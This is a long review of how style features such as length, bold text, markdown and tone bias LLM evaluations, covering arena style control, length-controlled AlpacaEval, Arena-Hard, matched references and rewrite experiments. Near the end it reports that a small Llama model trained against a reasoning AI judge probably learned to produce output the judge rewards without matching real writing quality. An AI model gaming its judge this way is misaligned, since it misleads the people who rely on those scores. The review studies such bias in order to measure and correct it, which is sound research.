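Vocabulary variety depends on an answer's content. An answer that covers four distinct points needs more different words than one that makes a single point four times, and so does an answer that names the specific statute or enzyme rather than speaking generally. Zilinskas and colleagues avoid calling the feature "richness" for this reason. A developer can remove bold text without changing the sentences, but has no comparable way to lower an answer's MATTR without changing its content, so a control that includes MATTR runs a much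 greater risk of over-adjustment.

### Conversation depth, topic and task

A one-standard-deviation lead in bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning when users voted after a single exchange, but 7.4% higher odds when they voted after two or more. These figures come from a regression with only formatting variables. The drop was just as clear in the full regression, from 15.8% to 3.1%. The association for vocabulary variety barely changed, from 16.2% to 13.7%.

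Zilinskas and colleagues hypothesize that headings and bold text, which help a voter find an answer's main points, may matter less once the voter has seen how each model follows instructions and responds to corrections. But users chose whether to continue their conversations, and those who continued may have had harder tasks or received two first answers that were too close to call. Either difference could also weaken the link between bold text and votes.

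The way formatting was measured could also produce part of the drop. The researchers combined the text of all the turns before the vote, so in a long conversation a given lead in bold phrases may be spread over several answers. If the tenth extra bold phrase matters less than the first, the coefficient will be smaller in long conversations even if voters respond to formatting as they did before. Length shows such diminishing returns. A one-standard-deviation lead in length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers and 6.3% higher odds among longer ones.

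Bold text had a positive coefficient in all fourteen subjects, from +15.0% in education to +63.7% in politics and government, though the intervals are wide for the smaller subjects. Allowing the coefficients to vary by subject barely changed the gap between short and long conversations, so subject matter probably doesn't explain the gap.

A single control for formatting can also miss effects that differ by task. In the formatting regression, the coefficient for code blocks is close to zero (+0.8%) over all battles, but it is +13.1% for coding requests and −6.1% for writing requests. Voters apparently like code blocks around code and dislike them around prose, which is sensible, but a control based on the average would correct for neither preference. The split by task is rough, since the prompts were sorted by keyword rules that nobody has validated on these data, and about a third ended up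 under "other".

These differences are still not causal effects. Both models answer the same prompt, so the topic alone cannot favour one side, but what bold text indicates may vary with the topic. In an answer about a legal dispute, the bold phrase may be the filing deadline. Voters who choose that answer may be rewarding the model for finding the deadline or for the bold formatting, and the coefficient would be the same in either case.

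### One coefficient for many users

Users may differ as much as tasks do. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for 115 Chatbot Arena users with at least 25 votes each. With Bradley–Terry scores, the average rank correlation between a user's ranking and the pooled one was only 0.04. With Elo ratings, which start every model at the same score and adjust it a little after each battle, the average was 0.43. They conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model.

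That conclusion is probably too strong, because these rankings are based on very few votes. The users averaged 59 prompts each across 20 models, so a typical user saw each model about six times. If everyone had identical tastes and the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 100 points, six battles per model would leave an error of roughly 140 points in each score, and a user's scores would correlate with the true ones at only about 0.57. For a user with 25 votes, the correlation would be about 0.41. So chance alone could produce something close to the Elo result. The Bradley–Terry figure is lower than chance would suggest, but this may be due as much to the fitting as to people's tastes, because with so few battles there will often be models that never lost, and those have no finite score.

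Gârbacea and colleagues also predicted users' ratings from the topics they asked about and the way they wrote. For Elo ratings, the predictions had 35% less error than giving everyone the average. However, the test included only 18 users, and the researchers chose the predictor's design by its performance on those same users, which weakens this as evidence of stable differences.

The evidence for differences between languages is firmer. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 votes in 116 languages from the same arena. Grok-4 ranked in the top five of 52 models overall but last when the ranking used only votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes Arabic. Grouping votes by language or language family also produced much more decisive rankings than grouping them at random, which is hard to explain by chance.

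The style coefficient is therefore an average over the votes the arena collected. If half of the voters don't care about bold text and it raises the odds by 42% for the other half, the pooled figure is about 19%. The adjustment is roughly right for the pool, too large for the first half and too small for the second. The model scores have the same limitation. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) constructs two populations that have different favourites but identical pairwise votes, so the Bradley–Terry model gives both the same ranking.

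The average can also shift when the mix of voters changes, even if the models and each person's preferences stay the same. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) expected more than 1.5 million students to use the arena in 2026 through an online digital-skills course. If students respond to formatting differently from earlier visitors, their arrival will change the coefficient and with it every adjusted score. This would be hard to detect, because the platform collects no data on age, profession or education. The published votes also lack user identifiers, so someone who votes fifty times has fifty times the weight of someone who votes once.

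### The test against outside benchmarks

Zilinskas and colleagues used rank correlations to compare the rankings with benchmarks that have right answers. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers calculated all three Compar:IA rankings from the same 127,092 battles and matched models between the rankings and benchmarks only when the versions were exactly the same.

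Their main yardstick was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method behind it. They give each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and fit

score = sigmoid(slope × (capability − difficulty))

to all the available results. This closely resembles the Bradley–Terry model, with benchmarks in place of opponents, and it likewise allows a comparison of models that never took the same test.

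| Benchmark | Models | Raw | Formatting control | Full control | Formatting minus raw (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 | −0.014 (−0.079 to 0.054) |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 | −0.011 (−0.063 to 0.035) |
| FrontierMath | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 | −0.044 (−0.223 to 0.000) |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 | −0.142 (−0.485 to 0.097) |
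| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 | −0.049 (−0.367 to 0.209) |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 | −0.014 (−0.149 to 0.073) |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 | −0.036 (−0.314 to 0.199) |

Formatting control lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, but every interval includes zero. The seven results are also not independent, because every row uses the same two Compar:IA rankings and many of the same models, and the Index draws on some of the other benchmarks in the table, including GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent results, which would all point the same way by chance only about once in 64 times.

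The two rows with more than thirty models are the most useful because their intervals are narrow enough to rule out some effects. For the Index, formatting control could have raised the correlation by at most 0.05, so a large improvement is unlikely among these models, though a small gain, a small loss and no change all remain possible. The evidence against full control is stronger, since its correlation with the Index differed from the raw ranking's by −0.081, with an interval from −0.199 to 0.005 that leaves hardly any room for an improvement. This fits the suspicion that vocabulary variety partly reflects a response's substance as well as its style.

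The Index comparison leaves out some of the models that style control moves furthest, including GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium. On the live Compar:IA leaderboard in July 2026, controlling for length and formatting lifted GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and dropped Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Many people would find the adjusted ranking more believable because of expectations they formed from other rankings. The comparison does include two Gemini models, and the control didn't help there. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores well above the older Gemini 2.5 Flash on the Index (154.9 to 140.3), but it ranked ten places behind on the raw leaderboard and fifteen places behind after the adjustment.

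Agreement with LMArena's rankings, by contrast, rose slightly. Formatting control raised the correlation from 0.792 to 0.800 against LMArena's raw ranking and from 0.768 to 0.808 against its style-controlled one, though again all the intervals for the changes include zero. The larger gain against the style-controlled ranking is to be expected, because two arenas that remove the same features from their scores should end up more alike, whether those features reflected bias or quality. Results were similar for the French-only LMArena rankings, with gains of 0.017 against the raw version and 0.072 against the controlled one.

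### Why capability is an imperfect standard

A helpful answer has to be correct and suit the person who asked. By Compar:IA's own classification, about a third of its prompts concern science, technology or education, and the rest cover subjects such as business, politics, the arts, health and cooking. A model that solves hard equations but writes stilted French should lose votes on a condolence letter, and a math benchmark such as FrontierMath would not measure that weakness. Compar:IA does not claim to measure technical ability, and says its ranking reflects users' subjective preferences, not the accuracy of the answers.

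The Index has weaknesses of its own. Ho and colleagues accept that a single number cannot fully describe a model's abilities. They found, for instance, that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI models, adds that specialised models may score low on the Index despite being very good in their own field. It also notes that the Index takes each model's best result on a benchmark across settings such as thinking effort. An arena visitor gets only one setting, which is not always the model's best. Termignon and colleagues write that in Compar:IA's early days, open-weight models ran without the system prompts that proprietary models usually have, which may have put the open-weight models at a disadvantage.

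A preference ranking can nevertheless agree closely with the Index. *Frontier Lag* reports a rank correlation of 0.918 between the Index and Chatbot Arena ratings across 53 models, compared with 0.717 for Compar:IA's raw ranking across 38. The two figures cover different models, and a set with a wider range of ability almost always gives a higher correlation. The audit did not compare raw with adjusted ratings, so its result is not evidence for style control. However, the result makes it harder to attribute Compar:IA's lower figure to preference votes in general. Compar:IA's models, its users and their tasks could also explain the lower figure.

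Agreement with capability is a flawed test of an adjustment, because removing a pure bias can lower that agreement if stronger models also format more. Suppose a model's raw score is the sum of its capability, a pleasant manner that no benchmark measures, and half its amount of formatting, which is pure bias. Capability, manner and formatting each have a standard deviation of 1. Formatting correlates with capability at 0.6, and manner is uncorrelated with either. The raw score then correlates with capability at 0.77. Removing the formatting bias completely lowers the correlation to 0.71, because formatting was a rough indicator of capability.

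Neither the lower correlations in the table nor higher ones would prove whether the controls removed quality or only bias. It is uncertain whether stronger models format more. Models with higher raw ratings on Compar:IA do (correlation 0.60), but those ratings come from the same votes and include any boost from formatting.

### Two readings and two rankings

Zilinskas and colleagues leave open whether the adjustment removed a bias or removed real quality, since better models may organise their answers more clearly. It probably did both to some extent. Either way, the models that format most would fall furthest after adjustment, so the almost perfect correlation between formatting and change after adjustment (−0.98) can't distinguish the two explanations. Doing so requires comparing answers with the same content but different formatting.

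For now, the researchers recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side and stating what the adjustment may have removed. This is good advice, particularly for a model like GPT-5.3, which ranked 47th or 1st on the same day depending on the adjustment setting. A reader who sees only one of those ranks will badly misjudge how much is known about the model. The researchers also want arenas to specify the adjustments in advance. Full control and formatting control produce noticeably different rankings, so an operator who chooses the features after seeing the results can unintentionally choose the ranking that looks right.

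## Length-controlled win rates for AI judges

In April 2024, four months before LMSYS added style control to its arena ranking, Dubois and colleagues published a length correction for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with a baseline's. AlpacaEval's developers had not corrected for length at first because people in their data showed biases similar to the AI judge's. But once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, a developer could raise a model's rank by making its answers longer. The corrected score estimates what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

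### How the correction works

The method starts with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preferences:

P(judge prefers the tested model) = sigmoid(θ + φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation) + ψ × γ)

- *Model identity (θ)* is how much better or worse the tested model is than the baseline.
- *Length (φ)* is how much the judge's preference changes with the difference in length. The tanh function flattens large differences: a lead of one standard deviation counts as 0.76, a lead of two counts as 0.96, and no lead counts as more than 1.
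- *Instruction difficulty (γ)* is how hard the baseline finds an instruction, and ψ is how closely the tested model's wins follow that difficulty.

The instruction term mainly makes the other estimates more precise, but it also removes a possible confounder. For instance, if the baseline's answers to coding questions are both brief and poor, the tested model will tend to give longer answers and win on those questions, and a regression without γ would attribute those wins to length.

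To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for each of the 805 instructions, and average the results. As with the raw win rate, a model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the two models turns a score of 30% into 70%.

First, a joint regression on all the models, with ψ fixed at one, estimates the difficulty of each instruction. The researchers then keep those difficulties and fit θ, φ and ψ separately for each model, so adding a new model never changes an old score. They minimise cross-entropy loss, using five-fold cross-validation and a penalty on large coefficients to prevent overfitting. The penalty on φ also makes the regression attribute bad results to the model before length. A developer could still game the adjusted score with output with almost no content.

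Here is a small invented case with three instructions, where θ is −0.4, φ is 0.8 and ψ is 1.

| Instruction | Length difference (standard deviations) | Difficulty for baseline (γ) | Chance of winning at actual lengths | Chance of winning at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | +2 | 0.6 | 73% | 55% |
| Second | +1 | 0 | 55% | 40% |
| Third | −0.5 | −0.6 | 20% | 27% |
| Average | | | 49% | 41% |

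For the first instruction, the sum is −0.4 + 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 = 0.97, which the sigmoid converts to 73%. Without the length term, the sum is 0.2, or 55%. On the third instruction, the model's answer was shorter, so the correction helps it. Overall, the model looked about level with the baseline, but its win rate at equal length is only 41%.

The arena regression has one length coefficient for all models, whereas here each model has its own φ, which depends on whether the model did better on the instructions where it wrote more than the baseline. The correction removes the gain from longer answers whether the judge preferred them for their substance or their bulk. If a model's longer answers win because they are more thorough, its φ is large and its win rate falls a lot, while a model that pads without impressing the judge has a small φ and loses little.

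### Evidence for the correction

Dubois and colleagues first checked whether a model could still change its score by being more or less verbose. They told models either to be as concise as possible while giving the necessary information, or to answer with as much detail as possible.

| Model and type of win rate | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline), raw | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
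| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline), length-controlled | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, raw | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, length-controlled | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
| Claude 2.1, raw | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, raw | 7.4 | 9.2 | 12.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, length-controlled | 15.8 | 19.3 | 22.0 |

The correction worked very well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, but much less well for Claude 2.1, whose range shrank only from 15.2 points to 12.1, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose range grew from 5.4 to 6.2. Percentage points understate the improvement, because the correction also raised the latter two models' scores towards 50%, where the same change in odds covers more points. Being verbose instead of concise multiplied Claude 2.1's odds of winning by 3.2 before the correction and by 2.0 after it.

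Some of the remaining difference may reflect answer quality. An instruction to be concise changes an answer's content as well as its length, and a short answer can leave out things the user needed. Identical win rates across a row would therefore not prove that the correction was right.

Controlling for length changed the ranking a good deal. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Snorkel's version of Mistral, which used best-of-16 and wrote answers 28% longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. It had been ahead of Claude 3 Opus, which rose from 29.0% to 40.4%. Open-weight models lost the most places, which fits the suspicion that their developers had been tuning for a judge biased toward long answers.

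The best-known result is that length control raised the win rates' rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The bootstrap p-value for the increase was 0.07, so chance could plausibly explain it. Two simpler corrections did slightly worse. One averaged the model's win rate on instructions where it wrote more than the baseline with its win rate where it wrote less, which gave a correlation of 0.95. The other divided the win rate by a function of the length difference, which gave 0.96.

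This validation is also limited because its target, the arena ranking, was not yet adjusted for length, and arena voters rewarded length too. If the correction brought AlpacaEval closer to that ranking, the raw benchmark had probably been favouring verbose models more than the voters did. That is a good reason to reduce the influence of length, but not evidence that it should be removed entirely. Dubois and colleagues call the arena a "silver standard" and accept that its users may focus on surface features.

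In a later comparison of 20 leading models, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) found in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* that length-controlled AlpacaEval had a rank correlation of 0.919 with the unadjusted English arena ranking and 0.881 with a style-controlled ranking. The correlation was lower even though both sides were now adjusted for length. This doesn't prove that the length correction failed, because the style-controlled ranking also adjusted for markdown and used only votes on hard prompts. But it does make 0.98 look like a generous estimate of how well the benchmark orders the best models.

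### Style control in Arena-Hard

Li and colleagues selected 500 demanding prompts from 200,000 arena prompts to build a benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, first writes its own solution, then rates the tested model's answer against an older GPT-4's on a five-point scale. It does this twice, swapping the order of the answers, to cancel any preference for the first position.

The scores come from a Bradley–Terry regression with the same four style features as the arena, except that the markdown features are densities (headers, lists or bold passages per token) instead of counts. This helps to separate formatting from length, because a long answer with an ordinary density of bold text no longer counts as heavily formatted.

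The style-controlled benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.986 with the style-controlled arena ranking for hard English prompts, compared with 0.949 for the raw benchmark. A fairer baseline is 0.967, the correlation when neither the benchmark nor the arena ranking was adjusted. Some of the rise from 0.967 to 0.986 is expected, as it was for Compar:IA and LMArena, because both adjustments removed the same features.

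A set of experiments with different instructions is more informative:

| Instruction to the model | Llama 3.1 70B, raw | Llama 3.1 70B, style control | Gemini 1.5 Flash, raw | Gemini 1.5 Flash, style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 | 78.6 | 75.5 |
| As much detail as possible | 53.5 | 39.8 | 80.0 | 71.2 |
| As much markdown as possible | 44.9 | 34.9 | 74.5 | 69.3 |
| Never use markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 | 61.7 | 62.5 |
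| Be chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 | 68.2 | 61.5 |

Asking Llama for more detail raised its raw score by 9 points, but with style control it scored 2 points below the version without that instruction. Li and colleagues conclude that developers cannot game the adjusted scores by manipulating length or markdown. That seems right for simple instructions like this one.

However, the table also contains signs of over-adjustment. The instruction to use more markdown gained Llama only 0.4 points on the raw score, so there was hardly any advantage to remove. Style control nevertheless put this version almost 7 points below the unprompted one. The likely reason is that the effect isn't linear. Removing markdown cost Llama 7 points, while adding more than it normally used gained it almost nothing. A regression with a single coefficient per feature draws a straight line through this, and so charges the heaviest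 users of markdown for a benefit they never received. (The instruction could also have made the content worse, which would have hidden a real gain from the markdown.)

Gemini, by contrast, lost 17 points on the raw score when told not to use markdown, and still lost 13 with style control. Either the control missed most of the effect of formatting, or the instruction made the answers worse. The answers were also about a fifth shorter.

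None of the four features measures tone, so the chatty answers test the control on something it was not designed to adjust for. Being chatty lowered Gemini's score by about 10 points before style control and 14 after it, since the control also penalized the extra length. GPT-4 Turbo's judgments evidently did not show the preference for a cheerful manner that Chen and colleagues found among arena voters, though chatty and cheerful are not quite the same.

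### Comparing answers of similar length

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdapAlpaca, a benchmark that compares a model's answer with a reference answer in the same length range. For each AlpacaEval instruction, GPT-4 wrote five references, one in each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. Because the judge sees two answers of roughly equal length, AdapAlpaca avoids the extrapolation that a regression needs to estimate the result at equal length.

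The method rests on Hu and colleagues' theory of why long answers win, which treats an answer's quality as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability is the chance that the judge finds the answer acceptable. It depends on qualities such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, but not on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it tends to grow with length. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction.

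Hu and colleagues tested desirability and information mass separately, using GPT-4's answers. Three copies of the same answer, pasted together, contained no more information than one and lost to the original more often than they won. Answers that were illogical, biased or full of unrelated detail also did badly, though they had about as much information mass as the originals. When the prompt didn't change desirability, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary ones beat concise ones. They conclude that length affects the judge mainly through the amount of information in an answer.

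If so, length is largely a by-product of something users want, and controlling for length will remove real quality. The experiments support the direction of both effects, but it is an assumption that they simply add together. Entropy is also a rough measure of useful information, because a surprising digression has high entropy.

The researchers then asked people to judge the same comparisons. The figures are win rates for GPT-4 under three prompts, the last of which asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers.

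| Prompt | People, usual reference | AI judge, raw | AI judge, length-controlled | People, matched reference | AI judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The length-controlled win rate is meant to estimate the result at equal length, so people's verdicts on the length-matched references are a better standard for it than their verdicts with the usual reference. It differs from the verdicts on the matched references by under 6 points on average. With the usual reference, the average difference is 16 points, much larger than for the raw win rate. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign of inherent problems with the metric, but people were comparing answers of different lengths in that case.

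The remaining gap is still worrying for the last prompt. People preferred those answers 58.9% of the time when the lengths were similar, but the regression estimated 49.4%, so it seems to have removed a real advantage along with the effect of length. These results cover one model under three prompts, so the error may not be the same size across a whole leaderboard.

Matching can also be used to check how much of a training gain comes from length. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, tends to make answers longer. It lengthened the answers of three sizes of the Tülu 2 model by 39% to 45%. The largest model's win rate rose by 8.3 percentage points on AlpacaEval and 7.0 on AdapAlpaca. The smallest model's rose by 4.7 and 3.2. Most of the gain in percentage points therefore remained on AdapAlpaca. However, the models started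 from higher win rates there, and on the log-odds scale only 53% to 67% of the gain remained.

Matched references also have weaknesses. The length ranges are wide enough that a 30-word answer can be compared with a 190-word one, which may be why people still disliked GPT-4's concise answers. If GPT-4 has stretched a reference to 900 words for a simple question, the reference will be full of padding and easy to beat. A model that is good at judging how much to write gets no credit for it, because the reference is always matched to the length of its answer.

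### Correcting the judge towards people

Style control removes all of a feature's estimated effect. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a correction meant to help predict human preferences should remove only the part of the effect on which the AI judge and people differ. If both value a feature, removing its effect from the judge's scores makes the judge agree with people less.

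Their model, Bridge, assumes that an AI judge's score is a distorted version of a human one:

judge's score = β × human score + γ × presentation features

Nobody can observe the human score directly, so the researchers convert the judge's probability for each verdict into a score, then regress people's actual verdicts on that score and the features. A negative γ means that people value the feature more than the judge does.

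They applied this to six AI judges on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, starting from 47 measured features and merging strongly correlated ones. Every judge differed significantly from people on three features. People valued length more than the judges did, with coefficients from −0.54 for GPT-4.1 to −2.05 for GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in that family. People also valued creativity and engagement more. The judges valued bold text more than people did, with coefficients from 0.25 to 0.77.

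The result for length appears to contradict the case for length-controlled AlpacaEval, and Maia Polo and colleagues found the same pattern for AlpacaEval's usual judge, GPT-4 Turbo. They suggest, plausibly, that the difference comes from analysing individual answers instead of model averages. In ordinary arena answers, length may mostly be a sign of completeness. But some of the longest answers on the AlpacaEval leaderboard came from models that developers had tuned for an AI judge, and their length may have been a much worse sign of quality.

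Random errors in the judge's scores might also explain part of the length result. Suppose a judge rewards length exactly as much as people do, but its scores are noisy. The regression will then give the judge's score less weight, and the length coefficient will pick up the rest of people's taste for long answers. People will appear to value length more than the judge does, even though the two are the same. Noise is less likely to explain the result for bold text. Arena voters generally like bold text too, so noise would push its coefficient in the opposite direction from the one observed.

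The evidence on tone is mixed. On BigGen Bench, a set of tasks with detailed scoring rubrics, people gave more weight than the judges to positive sentiment, but the coefficients for two other sentiment measures in the same regression had the opposite sign. Maia Polo and colleagues describe all these coefficients as associations because they did not change any answers.

Bridge is useful when human votes are the target and only a few are available. With 20 to 320 human labels, it predicted people's verdicts better than the raw judge did. Most of the improvement came from rescaling the judge's probabilities, which uses no presentation features. But Bridge can't remove the effects of superficial persuasion from a ranking, because it is designed to preserve people's biases.

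### Tone and the priorities of different judges

A correction fitted to one AI judge may not suit another. When Li and colleagues tested the unadjusted Arena-Hard, its rank correlation with the arena was 0.952 with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, 0.932 with GPT-4 Turbo and 0.770 with Claude 3 Opus. The choice of judge affected this correlation much more than the choice between raw and style-controlled scores.

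*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of why judges differ. It gave 21 AI judges 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 datasets. Each judge picked an overall winner and also picked which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, including verbosity, warmth, empathy, politeness and factual accuracy. The judges compared each attribute separately, with the answers in both orders, which took 182.7 million calls.

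This design separates what a judge notices from how much it cares. In one pair of workout plans, 8 judges preferred the first and 11 the second. Yet all 19 thought the second was more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer thought the first was more insightful. Across the dataset, when two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. (These figures leave out the two smallest models, which chose the answer in the second position about 80% of the time.)

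That percentage counts only comparisons in which each judge gave the same answer in both orders, about a fifth of the total. When Cao and colleagues used a single reading instead, agreement on attributes was 76.5%, no better than the 76.7% agreement on winners. Judges were also much more reliable on style than on accuracy, which matters for style control. Among judges that chose different winners, agreement was 96% on which answer was more verbose and about 90% on which was warmer, but only 64% on which was more factually accurate.

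To measure priorities, the researchers predicted each judge's choice of winner from the attributes, using the same majority opinion about the attributes for every judge. All 19 judges gave positive weight to a correct final answer, but the other weights varied widely:

- Empathy was among the three largest positive weights for five judges, and Gemma 3 27B weighted it above correctness.
- Mistral Small's largest weight was on formatting.
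- The weights on verbosity differed between judges 3.6 times as much as estimation error alone would produce.

The 87 attributes overlap, which makes their individual weights uncertain, as it does the coefficients for bold text and length in the arenas. Judges recognised a consistent difference in empathy in only about 15% of cases, so its weight depends on an unusual set of answers. Still, the weights were stable when the researchers split the data in half, and the differences between judges are so large that a style coefficient estimated with one judge can't safely be applied to another.

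The attributes that predict a winning answer also depend on the dataset. Picking the more verbose answer matches the label 79% of the time in Nectar, whose preference labels are AI-generated, but only 27% of the time in PPE Best-of-K, whose labels come from benchmarks. Across all the datasets combined, picking the warmer answer matches the label 66% of the time and picking the more verbose one 59%. These two figures cover different pairs and neither measures a causal effect, but they suggest that tone deserves at least as much attention as length. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard control for length or formatting, but not tone.

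Cao and colleagues propose learning new weights for the attributes from a sample of trusted labels, without changing the judge. This raised average agreement with the datasets' own labels from 66.5% to 72.0% on held-out pairs. The method could reduce the weight on warmth or verbosity, but only if the trusted labels reward those attributes less than the judge does. If it were trained on Nectar, it would learn weights that favor longer answers.

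### What researchers use now

The two corrections from 2024 are still in regular use. Two papers on training methods, *SP^2DPO* (2026) and *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026), report both raw and length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the AlpacaEval regression to a different task, judging how well answers suit a particular user. Length-matched references and models of the human–judge gap seem much rarer.

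Papers report Arena-Hard results less uniformly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives Arena-Hard v2 results both with and without style control. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* reports a plain win rate on the first version, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. In RSI Arena, Huang and colleagues list one Arena-Hard v2 score per model (12.0 for NVIDIA Instruct and 11.2 for the model that GPT-6 Astra trained), but give human ratings in both raw and adjusted forms. Scores from different papers are therefore often not comparable, even when they use a benchmark of the same name.

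Reporting both raw and length-controlled win rates also makes surprising results easier to explain. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences did unexpectedly badly on AlpacaEval. The paper suggests that the length correction caused this, since the model's answers were about 200 characters longer than a comparison model's. That may be right, but the correction removes only what the regression attributes to length, not a fixed amount per character. The raw win rates would show whether the model had an advantage to remove.

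*One Bias After Another* (2026) points out that the length-controlled win rate adjusts comparisons between whole systems. This is useful for a leaderboard, but best-of-N requires choosing between answers to the same prompt. A correction that works on average across prompts can miss or overcorrect the effect of length within a single prompt.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports the most troubling recent result, in its style-controlled Arena-Hard scores. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, trained against an AI judge that reasons before its verdict, scored 90.8% on the creative-writing prompts. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4%, and Athene-V2-Chat, which has 72 billion parameters, scored 24.2%. Given its small size, the Llama model probably learned to produce something that AI judges reward and that length, headers, lists and bold text don't measure,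 rather than learning to write almost as well as o3.

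## Experiments that change presentation and keep content fixed

A regression on existing votes can adjust only for features that somebody has measured. Comparing versions of an answer with the same content avoids this limit. If two versions differ only in which words are bold, the choice of facts can't explain why people prefer one of them. The researcher doesn't need to list possible confounders or assume that the effect of bold text is linear.

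These experiments assume that the edit changes nothing that affects the judgment except the target feature. Software can delete markup without changing the words, but changing length or tone requires new sentences, which may also change the content. The result also applies only to the kind of edit tested, so a test of padding provides little evidence about the effect of extra examples.

### Rewriting an answer twice

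Researchers usually ask a language model to write the edited version, and it tends to change more than they asked for. If they ask for a longer answer, it may also fix typos and tidy the layout. To correct for this, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, have the model rewrite an answer to change an attribute, then rewrite the result to change the attribute back. They compare the two rewrites with each other and not with the original, so both texts in the comparison have the model's tidy spelling.

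Write R(y) for the reward model's score of answer y, Re(y, 1) for a rewrite that has the attribute and Re(y, 0) for a rewrite that lacks it. The estimated effect of the attribute is then:

- *for an answer that originally had it:* R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))
- *for an answer that originally lacked it:* R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The average over all answers is the overall effect. Separate averages for the long and short answers are also useful, because shortening a long answer may not change its score by the same amount as lengthening a short one.

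To test the method, Reber and colleagues chose a feature that should not matter at all, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then added typos, which reward models dislike, only to the reviews that did. These are the scores for two of their examples:

| Review | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

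- *Naive estimate:* comparing the two originals gives −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4, as if an opening vowel cost 2.4 points.
- *One rewrite:* comparing each original with its first rewrite gives −2.0 and 0, an average of −1.0. The rewriter, GPT-4o, had corrected the typos without being asked.
- *Two rewrites:* comparing the rewrites with each other gives 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05.

Across the full dataset, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more typos, while the other two estimates became more negative.

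The same thing happens with length. In one of their examples, a reward model scored a short, carelessly typed forum answer about the controls in shooter games at 0.117 and the longer rewrite at 0.155, an apparent gain of 0.038. When GPT-4o shortened the rewrite again, the shortened version still scored 0.147, so only 0.007 of the gain came from length and the rest came from cleaner writing. In tests on several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects for length than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that the "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

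Reber and colleagues prove that the errors cancel on average if two conditions hold. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must add to the attribute's own effect without interacting with it. The errors might also cancel without these conditions. Length probably violates the first condition, because lengthening an answer adds details and shortening it cuts them. RATE would then count the effect of the details as an effect of length. If the reward models give higher scores to detailed answers, this should have made the length estimates too large, which makes their small size more convincing.

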